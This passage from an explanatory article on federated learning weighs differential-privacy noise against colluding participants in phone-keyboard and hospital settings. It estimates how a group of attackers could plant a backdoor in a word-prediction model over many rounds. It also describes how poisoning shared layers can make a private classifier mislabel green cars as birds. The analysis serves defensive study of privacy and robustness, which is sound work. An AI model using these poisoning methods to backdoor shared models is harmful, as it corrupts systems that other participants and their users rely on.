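A single phone therefore provably has little influence, but the guarantee doesn't help against someone who controls five. Against larger groups, the keyboard relies on clipping and the large number of participants, which may not be enough. Suppose 0.01% of 15 million phones, or 1,500, cooperate. On average, 0.65 of them would be among the 6,500 phones in a round. With a clipping limit of 5, they could together move the model by about 1.5 over 3,000 rounds, before accounting for momentum and the server's learning rate. The restaurant backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed their word-prediction model by about 0.67 (the update had length 53.3 after being scaled up 80-fold). The comparison is rough because the two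 models differ, but it suggests that a group of attackers could still plant a backdoor over many rounds if nobody else's data correct it.

### Why ten hospitals can't afford the same noise

The amount of noise depends on how much one participant can contribute, not on the number of participants, m. The server adds the noise once to the sum and then divides by m, so a larger group gets the same protection with less noise in the average.

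In the earlier example, four participants hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the shared value settles at 2. With S = 1 and Google's noise multiplier of 7, the noise in each round's average would have a standard deviation of 1.75, almost as large as the shared value. With 6,500 participants, the standard deviation would be about 0.001.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this effect on the keyboard. They trained models with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54, and again with both numbers 13 times as large (6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7). On more than three language tasks, the final accuracy was about the same or slightly better with the larger group, even though the privacy protection was far stronger.

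Phones have a second advantage, because each one takes part only a few times. Ten hospitals would probably all join every round, and if the noise is independent between rounds, each round adds 1/(2z²) to the privacy loss measured by zCDP. To keep the total at 0.25 over 500 rounds, the hospitals would need a noise multiplier z of about 32. Dividing by ten to get the average update would leave noise with a standard deviation of 3.2S in each parameter, while the average of the ten updates can't be longer than S across all parameters. Some of the noise cancels over many rounds, but an honest update has to spread its limited length over perhaps millions of parameters, while the noise affects each of them at full strength.

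This explains why Melis and colleagues couldn't get a model to learn with participant-level privacy in their experiments, which had at most 30 participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clipping and noise weakened their backdoor but also made the model less accurate at its main task. Their rounds combined at most 100 updates, so the noise reduced their model's accuracy much more than it does Google's.

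Some loss of privacy or accuracy is hard to avoid with any method. *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a weighted sum of the two losses can't fall below a certain positive value. The paper uses its own measure of privacy, which depends on how much an attacker's beliefs about the data change. The minimum varies by problem, so the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy a given group of hospitals would lose.

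Hospitals could protect individual records instead, which takes less noise. But a dishonest hospital can alter thousands of records at once. At ε = 1 per record, the bound would be e multiplied by itself thousands of times, which is too large to limit the hospital's influence in practice.

A small group can still use clipping without noise, which prevents model replacement but gives no formal privacy guarantee. Pretraining on public data and sharing fewer parameters would reduce how much the noise harms the model, though probably not enough for a group of ten.

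### Keeping part of the model private

A participant with plenty of its own data can also protect itself by relying less on the broadcast. In personalised federated learning, each participant shares some of what it learns but ends up with its own model. This approach suits hospitals better than phones, because a hospital may have enough patients to train a useful model alone. AIhub's *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* (2023) describes research that combines privacy with personalised models for small groups of organisations. The researchers applied it to pandemic forecasting and won a first prize of $100,000 in a competition held by the US and UK governments.

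One approach is to mix the shared model with a private one. Suppose the hospital with the number 3 uses the average of its own number and the shared value. When the shared value is 2, the hospital's model is 2.5. If an attacker moves the shared value to 10, the hospital's model moves to 6.5, half as far as the shared value moved. The hospital also gets only half the benefit of the others' honest contributions. It can test different mixtures on its own patients and reduce the weight of a shared model that has become worse for them. These tests won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur among those patients.

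Participants can also share the lower layers of a network, which turn an image into features, and keep their final layers private. The children's hospital could then fit its own final layer to its patients without needing the server to accept an unusual one. An attacker can still change the features that this layer receives, though it can't change the layer directly.

Suppose the shared layers turn cars into the features (1, 0) and birds into (0, 1). An honest participant trains a private final layer that classifies (0, 1) as "bird". The attacker then trains the shared layers to turn green cars into (0, 1) as well. The private layer still classifies birds and other cars correctly, but it classifies green cars as birds. The participant's training would correct this only if its data included green cars.

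Experiments with ordinary shared models support the idea that an attacker can use these layers. Herath and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor and Melis and colleagues' active property test both relied on changing a model's internal features. Perifanis and Pavlidis found that a backdoor confined to the final layer was weak.

None of these experiments gave the honest participants private final layers, so the results don't show how often a backdoor would survive in a personalised model. That probably depends on how similar the private layers are. If every participant's final layer treats the feature (0, 1) as a bird, one change to the shared layers affects them all. If the participants have different classes or very different data, the attacker can't easily predict how each final layer will treat a given feature.
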